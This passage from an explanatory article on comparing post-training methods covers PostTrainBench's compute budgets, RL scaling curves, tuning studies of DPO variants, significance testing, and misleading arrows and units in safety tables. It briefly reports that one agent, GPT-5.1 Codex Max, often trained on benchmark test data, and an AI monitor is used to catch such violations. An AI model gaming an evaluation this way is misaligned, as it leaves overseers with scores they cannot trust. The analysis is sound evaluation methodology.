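One remedy is to count the failed runs and the search as part of the compute budget. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark for AI agents that train other models. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 processor. It has internet access but no starter code, data or suggested method. It may try any method, but it must not train on the test data, alter the test or submit a different model. Another AI system checks for violations, and a run that breaks the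 rules gets the score of the model it started with.

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to write code. The agent's first attempt used about 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, got a working model, and started a final run with 48 minutes left. The final model solved 37.3% of the problems. The failed attempt used more than half of the agent's budget, but an ordinary paper might have reported only the final run.

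Each agent has 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four pretrained models with seven benchmarks. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' own post-training brought smaller gains. The table shows this average and the scores on three benchmarks, which test function calling (BFCL), school maths (GSM8K) and coding (HumanEval). Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request to another program.

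| Row | Average | BFCL | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Pretrained models, examples in prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best agent) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 |
| Official instruct models | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 |

The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on the public leaderboard in late April 2026. The leading agents have clearly improved on the pretrained models, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Opus 4.6 gains 15.7 points over the models tested without examples, but only 5.1 over the same models with examples in the prompt. With the published weights, function calling alone adds 5.5 points to the second comparison, so the other six benchmarks together lower the average by about 0.4 points.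 Opus 4.6's lead over the stronger baseline therefore comes from one narrow skill, although Epoch AI writes that the final score reflects "broad post-training competence". Rank and colleagues themselves expect that agents can reach around 30% mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

Google, Hugging Face and the Qwen team post-trained and released the official instruct models. PostTrainBench's leaderboard page calls these models "not directly comparable" to the agents because their training usually took more than ten hours on one processor. Rank and colleagues estimate that such training takes thousands of GPU-hours. A developer also has to train one model for every kind of use, while the agent has the much easier task of training a separate model for each benchmark.

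This helps explain the three cases in which an agent beat the official model. Two were in function calling, where the agent scored 89% to the official model's 67% on Gemma 3, and 91% to 84% on SmolLM3. The third was in graduate-level science, where an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. Rank and colleagues call that gain substantial, but the test has 448 questions and a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The 89% came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which often trained on the function-calling test data. Runs that do this should receive the untrained model's score if the monitor detects them.

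Even between agents, the fixed budget covers only time on the H100, not the computation used in running the agents themselves. Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in fees, apparently for a full set of 28 tasks, while GPT-5.2 cost under $35. Renting the H100 for the same set costs at most about $840. Agents may also download datasets that stronger models wrote, and Opus 4.5 once wrote its own training examples. The computation used to write this data doesn't count towards the ten hours either, though any time spent waiting for it does.

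Many agents also stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, so their scores reflect only part of the budget they were offered. The leaderboard later included rows for agents that the organisers prompted to continue whenever they stopped too soon.

The limit probably influences the choice of method too. All the agents relied mainly on SFT, and only Claude models tried GRPO. At the invented speeds used above, a team with ten hours could run the SFT example 34 times but couldn't finish the GRPO example once. PostTrainBench's models are smaller, so reinforcement learning takes less compute, but SFT still leaves more time for failed attempts and tuning.

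### When performance curves cross

Any fixed budget shows each method at only one point in its training. After one hour, agents on PostTrainBench averaged between 10% and 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth hour. A five-hour limit would therefore have made Opus 4.5 look better relative to GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

Khatri and colleagues studied how the results of reinforcement learning change with computation. They describe a run with the formula

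R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of problems solved after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises around that point. A method can have a high ceiling and still learn slowly.

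Suppose two invented methods, X and Y, both start at 30%. Method X has a ceiling of 55%, with C_mid = 2,000 and B = 2. Method Y has a ceiling of 62%, with C_mid = 4,000 and B = 1.5.

| GPU-hours | Method X (%) | Method Y (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| 4,000 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| 8,000 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| 64,000 | 55.0 | 61.5 |

X would win by four points if each method were given 4,000 GPU-hours, but Y would win by almost four points if each were given 16,000. Both comparisons would be correct and use equal compute.

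When Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths, raising the limit on response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Larger batches also did worse at first and then overtook smaller ones. A team with a small compute budget could reasonably have rejected both changes.

Other changes affect mainly the ceiling or mainly the speed. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO also reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO in early comparisons. When the team put DAPO into its finished recipe, which it calls ScaleRL, the ceilings were similar, but CISPO was faster, with a B of 2.01 compared with 1.77 for DAPO. By the formula, a run makes 90% of its possible gain at 3.0 times C_mid with CISPO's B and at 3.5 times with DAPO's. The higher precision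 also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place. So the effect of a loss function or a precision setting depends on the rest of the recipe as well as on the budget.

Rankings of model sizes can also change with the compute budget. Qi and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens and a 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion, which takes the same compute by the 6ND rule. After further maths training, SFT and reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 20.1% on maths and the larger one 15.7%. The larger model scored lower even though its further maths training took four times as much compute, as each model trained on 50 billion tokens at that stage. When both sizes were pretrained on 160 billion tokens, the larger model scored 27.8% and the smaller one 17.5%. Doubling the larger model's pretraining data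 therefore raised its score by 12 points, which is surprisingly large and would be worth checking with another random seed.

The best stopping point also depends on the metric. In Qi and colleagues' SFT experiments, maths scores rose until about the eighth epoch, while scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked between the second and fourth. In reinforcement learning, single-answer accuracy peaked after 8 to 16 epochs, but the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell sharply after four. A comparison at 16 epochs would favour a method whose single-answer accuracy peaks late, and might understate the performance of one that had been better at four.

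Reporting the whole curve solves much of this problem, and it takes little extra compute because the scores come from checkpoints of the same run. Khatri and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter models every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about ±0.02 on the ceiling, so a gap of 0.01 is too small to show which of two methods has the higher ceiling. However, the held-out problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, and runs with small batches kept improving on them after their scores on outside benchmarks had stopped rising.

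Extending a curve beyond the data is riskier. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in maths such predictions are reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but that they are less reliable in coding and planning. It also notes that scores usually level off only late in training, after more computation than most teams can afford, and that until then a formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises steadily with the logarithm of computation, fits just as well. A small run may therefore show which method is ahead and which is improving faster, but it can't reliably show where either method's score will level off.

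## Which conditions should be equal, and which differences remain when they are?

Researchers can't make two methods equal in every respect, so they have to choose what to hold equal, and the best choice depends on the question they want to answer. In the invented run above, GRPO used 13 times as many operations as SFT on the same 10,000 prompts. With only SFT's compute, GRPO could train on about 750 of them.

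### Five rules of fairness

A comparison with equal data shows which method learns more from the same examples. This is the natural rule for a paper about a new loss, such as HyPO's. Another argument for it is that human labels are often the most expensive part of training. The rule favours methods that do a lot of computation on each prompt, such as GRPO, because it ignores how much computation each method uses.

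Comparing methods at equal compute, as in PostTrainBench, shows how a team should spend a fixed number of processor-hours. The argument for this comparison is that developers pay for those hours, so an expensive method's gains should justify its cost. It favours methods that need little compute, such as SFT.

A comparison with identical hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) shows the effect of swapping one loss for another in an existing training script and changing nothing else. It takes little compute, is easy to check, and prevents researchers from tuning their own method more than the others. But it favours whichever method the settings happen to suit.

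There is good evidence that tuning every method matters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) re-tested optimizers whose developers claimed that they made pretraining 1.4 to 2 times as fast as it is with AdamW, the standard choice. With careful tuning for every optimizer, the best were 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, with nine newer variants. The ten methods worked best at different learning rates, but after tuning, their best scores were within 1–2% of each other.

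Equal tuning effort shows what a competent team could get from each method with that much searching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends this rule, arguing that fairness means "a comparable opportunity to perform well" and not necessarily the same settings. It recommends reporting each method's search space, the number of trials and the metric used to choose the best one. The rule favours methods with few settings, because sixteen trials can cover all combinations of four values for two settings, but only two or three values per setting when there are three. It also takes a lot of compute. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which compares ways to reduce bias in vision models, tuned every method separately on every dataset and used over 10,000 GPU-hours.

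The last rule is to compare each method at its best or as released, as in STAR-1's comparison with the whole of SafeChain. Developers can use the results to choose among available recipes, and nobody can complain that a rival reimplemented their method badly. However, the rule favours teams with the most data and compute, because the benefits of those resources then look like benefits of the method.

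### The case against strict matching

Strict matching can handicap a method designed for a different budget. If a team cuts GRPO's compute to match SFT's, 750 prompts may be too few for a method that learns by trial and error. If it raises SFT's compute to match GRPO's without adding data, SFT repeats the same examples many times and may overfit.

Requiring the same training pipeline can also change the result. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines SFT and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. When they trained ORPO in its original form, for up to two epochs to keep the budgets similar, it reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 14.8%, compared with 23.4% for DPO after an SFT stage. ORPO reached 24.1%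 when they gave it its own SFT stage and removed the SFT term from its loss.

DPO leads ORPO by almost nine points if each method runs as designed, and the two are about level if both go through the same pipeline. The shared pipeline is better for comparing losses, but it takes away one of ORPO's main attractions, which is needing only one stage.

### Eight methods with similar tuning

In the main experiments of their ICML 2026 paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight direct alignment methods using the same two-stage pipeline. These methods train on preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues, then applied each method using the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. They used the same pipeline on Mistral 7B, and tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on maths.

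For each method, the team searched a grid of settings, usually four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and at least six values of β. The range of β had to differ between methods because β scales different quantities in different losses. DPO multiplies it by a difference in total log-probability, while SimPO uses a difference in average log-probability per token. With 300-token responses, a β of 0.1 in SimPO gives each token about the same weight as a β of 0.0003 in DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the best β was 1.0 for SimPO, 0.003 for DPO and 0.0003 for a method called NCA.

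The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval (length-corrected) and Arena-Hard. The base model is the model after SFT. The number of settings is calculated from the published grids.

| Method | Type of loss | Settings tried, 8B | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Delta, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | – | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.4 | 26.8 | +16.5 | 19.0 |
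| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.2 | 28.2 | +17.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 10.6 | 27.7 | +17.4 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 10.7 | 28.3 | +18.0 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 10.4 | 23.2 | +12.9 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 10.3 | 23.2 | +12.9 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 10.6 | 23.2 | +12.9 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 10.6 | 20.8 | +10.5 | 13.5 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that most of the advantages other papers claim over DPO disappear after tuning. On the smaller model, no method scores higher than DPO on AlpacaEval. On the larger one, IPO, SimPO and ORPO lead DPO by 0.8 to 1.4 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so these leads could easily be due to chance. The other four methods score lower than DPO.

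ORPO leads by 4.9 points on the raw AlpacaEval win rate, which isn't corrected for length. That lead is harder to dismiss, but it may come from longer answers. ORPO's top score also depends heavily on a single setting. Averaged over each method's three best settings, DPO has the higher length-corrected score, 26.2 to ORPO's 25.7.

Tuning β made a large difference to ORPO and ASFT, whose original versions have no β and so behave as if it were 1. For ASFT, the best β added 8.3 points on AlpacaEval with the 8-billion-parameter model and 43.4 points on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, with the 3-billion-parameter model. After tuning, ASFT's summaries beat the reference summaries 87% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for the other seven methods. With β fixed at 1, ASFT would have looked far worse than the others.

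### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The remaining difference is between pairwise and pointwise losses. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores a loss assigns to the preferred and rejected responses. In DPO, for example, a response's score is the increase in its log probability relative to the reference model. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each score, so it also depends on whether both are high or low.

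Suppose the good response has a score of r₁ = 3 and the bad one has r₂ = 1. With β = 1, DPO's loss is −log σ(2), or 0.13, and it stays the same if both scores fall by 2. ASFT's loss is −log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₂), which the same shift lowers from 1.36 to 0.63. Training with ASFT therefore favors this shift, although it doesn't widen the gap between the two scores.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the four pairwise methods score an average of 5.1 points higher than the other four on AlpacaEval and 4.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. The team tested these gaps by dividing the eight methods into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. The actual grouping gave the largest gap of the 70 on both benchmarks, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value this test can produce. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval gap was only 0.5 points, with p = 0.057.

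The maths results, which don't use a language model as judge, show a smaller gap. Averaged over six benchmarks, the pairwise methods lead by 0.8 points on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 1.5 points on the 14-billion-parameter one. These leads are small compared with the 6 to 9 points that each method adds to the SFT model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on adjusting the general level of scores for each prompt. They tested this on tiny neural networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers. When they added a constant to both numbers for about half the prompts, pairwise losses did better in medium-sized networks. They had no clear advantage in the smallest networks, and there was no difference in the largest. Without the constant, all the losses did equally well. This fits the Llama results, where the gap was clear only for the larger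 model on the harder task. Still, the networks had at most eight hidden units, so these results are weak evidence about language models.

### Was the tuning really equal?

The number of settings tried on the larger Llama ranged from 7 for SimPO to 36 for NCA. The team tried only one learning rate for SimPO, relying on earlier work with the same datasets and model size. The difference in the number of settings can't easily explain the main result, since the pairwise methods had 67 trials in total and the pointwise methods had 112.

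The range of the grid may matter more. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap. DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so they may also have had room to improve.

The team also chose settings by their AlpacaEval scores and then reported those scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that this has little effect on rankings. In its experiments on image classification and language understanding, tuning on the test set inflated accuracy by no more than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of models stayed the same on three datasets, and on two others one pair of adjacent models swapped places. Those tasks were much simpler than AlpacaEval, but the pairwise lead on Arena-Hard also makes it unlikely that tuning on AlpacaEval produced the gap.

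### How much SFT data the methods need

In a separate experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on seven amounts of UltraChat, from 1% (2,079 dialogues) to 100%, and then applied every alignment method to each resulting model. With 5–10% of the SFT data, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it. The final AlpacaEval score more than doubled when the SFT data increased from 3% to 5%. Without SFT, no method matched the result it got with the full dataset.

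Equal amounts of SFT data therefore matter a great deal in some ranges and hardly at all in others. If one method started from a model trained on 20,000 dialogues and another from a model trained on 200,000, the comparison would probably still be fair. With 6,000 and 10,000 dialogues, it would be badly unfair, even though the difference is much smaller.

### One learning rate for every method

Li's March 2026 preprint mostly uses the same hyperparameters across methods. In the main comparison, every method trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K's training problems with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the preference methods all used β = 0.1. KTO, one of these preference methods, learns from single responses marked good or bad. The table gives each method's change from the Instruct model on the GSM8K test, in percentage points.

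| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (score) | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| GRPO, token-level version | +26.8 | not run |
| SFT | +23.2 | +0.6 |
| IPO | +21.1 | +5.5 |
| KTO | +20.0 | +4.4 |
| DPO | +17.9 | +8.0 |
| SimPO | +7.5 | +10.0 |

SimPO has the smallest gain in the table at 1.5 billion parameters and the largest at 7 billion. SFT drops from second place to last. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict rankings from larger ones, and advises practitioners to test at the size they plan to use.

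SimPO's rise depends on the strict answer parser. With flexible parsing at 7 billion parameters, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO is fourth of five with 81.0%. SFT is still last, so part of the reversal remains.

The 7-billion-parameter results also come from effectively one training run per method. A bug made Li's software ignore the random seed when ordering the data, so supposedly separate runs were identical. Li fixed this and repeated the smaller experiments, which lowered SimPO's score at 1.5 billion parameters from 43.4% to 38.7%. The bug also produced the standard deviations of 0.0 beside some of the 7-billion-parameter scores, so they don't indicate precision. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters could easily be chance, even with strict parsing.

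### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained the original DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Comparing each variant with the original takes 19 significance tests. If no variant really differed from the original and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%.

Li uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each variant must reach p < 0.05/19 = 0.0026. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so it stays below 5% even if the tests are related.

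| Variant | Difference from DPO (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| AlphaPO | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Only these four variants would differ significantly from DPO in an uncorrected test. After the correction, only SimPO does, and it is worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains of about one point.

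Li says that five seeds are enough to detect a one-point difference 80% of the time, but with scores as variable as DPO's, a variant would have to lead by roughly eight points to have that chance of passing the test. ORPO's four-point lead failed it. The correction protects against false claims of improvement, but with only five runs per variant it also hides real improvements of moderate size. No variant has been shown to beat DPO, but ORPO and DPOP would be worth testing again with more seeds.

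It's also unclear how much the seed affected these 100 runs. Li reports that 12 of the 20 versions ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, yet every version's test scores vary between seeds. With identical training and Li's deterministic method of generating answers, the scores should have been identical too.

### Results outside the training task

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods differ by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on the harder problems of MATH. The gap is also 0.5 points on average over three tests of science and common sense, where no method scored more than 0.3 points above or below the base model. At 7 billion parameters, the gap is 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on those three tests.

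Li also says that the ranking changes on MATH, where SimPO rises from last to second. But a score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the five methods there is probably due to chance. Li concludes more broadly that the choice of algorithm matters only on the task used for training. That may be true of this training, which used one narrow dataset, but training on broader data could still produce differences on a wide range of tests.

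### How fair was Li's comparison?

Li argues that using default settings for the DPO variants reflects how practitioners work, and that tuning them all would take too many runs. The number of runs is not a strong reason at this scale. Trying 24 settings for each of the 20 versions would have taken about 270 GPU-hours by Li's own figures, including evaluation, compared with about 235 for the whole study.

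SimPO's settings don't appear to be its inventors' defaults, either. Its loss is −log σ(β(a₁ − a₂) − γ), where a₁ and a₂ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, and γ/β is the target for a₁ − a₂. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's inventors recommend a ratio of 0.5. At that ratio, the target is for the preferred response's tokens to be about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected response's, on a geometric average. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a ratio of 5, which raises the target to 148 times. Such an extreme target could well explain SimPO's poor result on the smaller model, although the same values gave the best strict score on the larger one.

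The learning rate may have put SFT at a disadvantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a rate six times as high for SFT, while Li's rate is within the range they searched for preference methods. Reinforcement learning may also have been at a disadvantage. Li's CISPO variant scored 5.2%, far below the base model, but Khatri and colleagues found that a loss of the same name worked well over a wide range of settings. Li's version may be different, but a score that low probably comes from the settings or the implementation.

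The methods used the same problems but learned from different responses. SFT imitated GSM8K's reference solutions, while the preference methods compared responses the model generated itself. Reference solutions should help a model that gets 31% of the problems right more than one that already gets 76%, which might explain why SFT gains so little on the larger model.

Compute was unequal as well. Each reinforcement learning run used two GPUs, and every other run used one. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO took 2.8 GPU-hours and SFT took 0.23, so GRPO's lead of 3.6 points came with 12 times the compute. Because GRPO needed extra hardware, Li didn't run it on the larger models, so the comparison at 7 billion parameters leaves out the best method on the small model.

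Finally, Li trained all the weights of the small models but used LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter one. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found almost no difference. But the strict parser rejected most correct answers at that size, so the check mainly measured formatting. It also can't rule out that LoRA behaves differently on a larger model. The shared learning rate may also help explain SFT's tiny gain at 7 billion parameters, because practitioners usually give LoRA a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. Li acknowledges that only full fine-tuning at that size could settle the question.

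### Do the two studies disagree?

Both studies found DPO hard to beat, and neither found a clear general advantage for any newer loss. Their agreement is useful because they followed different rules and used different tasks.

Li and Gorbatovski and colleagues seem to disagree about whether the type of loss matters. Li found no family of DPO variants that did consistently better, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found a five-point gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. Model size is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the tuning rule. Li compared the 20 versions only at 1.5 billion parameters, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference on AlpacaEval even at 3 billion.

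The disagreement about SimPO probably comes partly from the rule. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' maths experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the best β for DPO was 0.1, the value Li gave every preference method. For SimPO it was 20, the largest value tried. The best settings may differ in Li's setup, which used other data and started from the Instruct model, but a shared β of 0.1 seems to suit DPO much better than SimPO.

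At 7 billion parameters, the two studies find the same gap between DPO and SimPO once the parser is flexible. Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned models scored 83.0% on GSM8K with DPO and 78.9% with SimPO. The difference is 4.0 points before rounding, as it is in Li's results. SimPO's much larger deficit in Li's results at 1.5 billion parameters is still unexplained, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tested no model that small. A search over β and γ in Li's software would show how much of that deficit comes from the settings.

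## What do the arrows in a table mean, and when do they mislead?

An arrow in a column header shows whether higher or lower scores are better, while an arrow beside a number, as in "20 (↓20)", shows whether the score rose or fell. Readers need both to tell whether a change is an improvement, and even authors sometimes get this wrong.

### Arrows, colours and reversed metrics

With arrows for the observed changes, the invented table from the first section looks like this.

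| Change from the base model, in points (invented data) | Maths accuracy ↑ | Attack success rate ↓ | Over-refusal ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | ↓2 | ↓20 | ↑4 |
| Method B | ↓8 | ↓32 | ↑20 |

A change is an improvement when its arrow matches the one in the header. Method A's cells show down 2, down 20 and up 4, and only the drop of 20 is an improvement.

Colour helps if it shows whether a change is for the better or worse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with general-purpose ones, using a red line where the medical model has the higher rate of safety violations and a blue line where it has the lower. Under this scheme, only the middle column of the invented table would be blue. But if authors colour every rise green and every fall red, Method A's fall in attack success will look bad and its rise in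 over-refusal will look good.

Another remedy is to reverse some metrics so that higher is always better. Wang and colleagues did this for STAR-1 by reporting the share of safe responses. Method A's scores would then fall by 2 for maths, rise by 20 for safe responses and fall by 4 for harmless requests answered, and every downward arrow would mean a loss. This is probably the simplest solution, if authors reverse every column where lower is better and rename those columns to match.

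Metric names often suggest the wrong direction. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports its method's "lowest safety" scores as a success because the scores count safety errors. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts three rates of harmful responses and one rate of over-refusal under the heading "Safety (↓)", which literally means that less safety is better.

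They also average the four columns. Training Qwen3-0.6B on DirectRefusal, a dataset of harmful requests with short, fixed refusals, lowers this average from 48.2 to 43.9. The arrow in the heading marks this as an improvement, but over-refusal rises from 5.2% to 83.6%.

### One minus sign for success and loss

Plus and minus signs, which some papers print instead of arrows, have the same problem. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 1,000 successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Each example includes a stronger model's explanation of the trick, followed by a refusal. The table gives some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen. The last column is calculated from the test sizes.

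| Test | Before | After | Change (points) | Change (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success ↓ | 79.75 | 14.25 | −65.50 | −262 of 400 |
| GSM8K, accuracy ↑ | 81.96 | 85.44 | +3.48 | +46 of 1,319 |
| AIME 2024, accuracy ↑ | 53.33 | 56.67 | +3.34 | +1 of 30 |
| MATH-500, accuracy ↑ | 86.20 | 82.40 | −3.80 | −19 of 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy ↑ | 53.03 | 53.54 | +0.51 | +1 of 198 |

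A minus sign marks the paper's main success in the HarmBench row but a loss in the MATH-500 row. Another of the paper's tables has "lower is better" in its caption, but this is wrong for the column showing how many turns an attacker needed. That number rose by 4.22, from 4.86 to 9.08, an improvement because the model became harder to attack.

### Small changes and large ones

Shen and colleagues write that AIME 2024 improves by 3.34 points and describe the 3.80-point drop on MATH-500 as modest. The two changes are similar in points, but the AIME gain is a single problem, or about a third of a standard error, while the MATH-500 loss is 19 problems and more than two standard errors. The loss is probably real, but the AIME gain is no evidence of improvement.

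An arrow on a tiny change can also make a method look harmful. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports over-refusal of 1.33% for its base model and 1.86% for its own model on 913 harmless prompts. That 40% relative rise is a difference of about five prompts, barely more than one standard error.

Changes this small are common when a language model does the scoring. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected the main improvement claimed in each of many papers that use such benchmarks. Among the 60 improvements it could convert to a scale from 0 to 5, the median was 0.28 points. All of the paper's estimates of the smallest difference that would stand out from measurement error are larger than this. The paper claims only that the improvements and errors are similar in size, but that is enough to make many of the upward arrows doubtful.

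Without numbers, arrows also make a 0.3-point change look the same as a 30-point one. On Qwen3-4B, Shen and colleagues' method lowers attack success by 40 points on HarmBench and by 0.96 points on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Both changes would get one downward arrow. The AdvBench change is only about five prompts out of 520, but it took the rate to zero, so no larger improvement was possible. Readers can see this only if they have the starting score as well as the change.

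### Per cent or percentage points

Papers often use a per cent sign for both percentage-point changes and relative changes, so readers have to work out which one a table shows.

Wang and colleagues say that STAR-1 improves safety by an average of 40% across five models. This must mean 40 percentage points. In relative terms, the first three models' safety rates rise by 152%, 106% and 70%, so the average gain would be 66% even if the other two models had not improved.

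Sometimes a paper's text doesn't make clear whether a change is in percentage points or relative to the base model's score. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that its method lowers the average attack success rate by about 20 to 40 percentage points on four models, but its next paragraph gives reductions of "approximately 20–60%" for individual attacks, which could mean either. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* states the unit clearly, reporting that average safety error fell by 15.56 to 30.42 percentage points.

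### Safety Tax and the choice of reference

An arrow can also flip when the reference changes. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how safety training affects a reasoning model's abilities. The study started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason. It then fine-tuned this model for five epochs on 1,000 examples from either SafeChain or DirectRefusal.

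The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 test prompts that got a harmful answer, as judged by a moderation model. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500. Changes are in percentage points, and those from the original model are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Harmful score ↓ | Change from reasoning model | Change from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
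| Original model | 16.7 | – | – |
| Reasoning model | 60.4 | – | +43.7 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.8 | −29.6 | +14.1 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 0.8 | −59.6 | −15.9 |

| Model | Reasoning score ↑ | Change from reasoning model | Change from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8 | – | – |
| Reasoning model | 63.4 | – | +22.6 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 56.3 | −7.1 | +15.6 |
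| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 32.5 | −30.9 | −8.3 |

Both of SafeChain's arrows flip when the reference changes from the reasoning model to the original model. The resulting model is safer than the reasoning model but worse at reasoning, and it is more harmful than the original model but better at reasoning. A developer deciding whether to add SafeChain to a reasoning model should use the reasoning model as the reference. One deciding whether to replace the original model should use the original, and would find that harmful answers nearly double.

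DirectRefusal's arrows don't change direction. It has the lowest harmful score in the table, but its reasoning score is below the original model's, so the safety training removed all of the gain from reasoning training.

SafeChain reverses about two-thirds of the rise in harmful answers, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that safety training can restore a reasoning model's safety is only partly true for SafeChain. They call the original model the "base model" but measure the effects of safety training from the reasoning model. A reader who takes "base model" in the usual sense could easily assume that the harmful score fell from 16.7.

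The paper reports that harmful score fell by 59.6% for DirectRefusal and 29.1% for SafeChain. These figures are percentage points, and the second should be 29.6 according to the paper's table. The relative reductions are 99% and 49%. Someone who read 29.1% as a relative reduction would calculate a final score of 42.8 for SafeChain instead of 30.8. The reasoning losses, printed as 7.09% and 30.91%, are also in points, and the relative losses are 11% and 49%.

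Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models trained from the same original. After SafeChain, their harmful scores were 42.1 and 30.5, so all three models ended well above 16.7. For one of them, LIMO32B, the score rose from 29.5 to 30.5. That rise is ten prompts in 1,000 and probably noise, but SafeChain brought no measurable safety benefit for that model, and its accuracy on GPQA fell by eight points.

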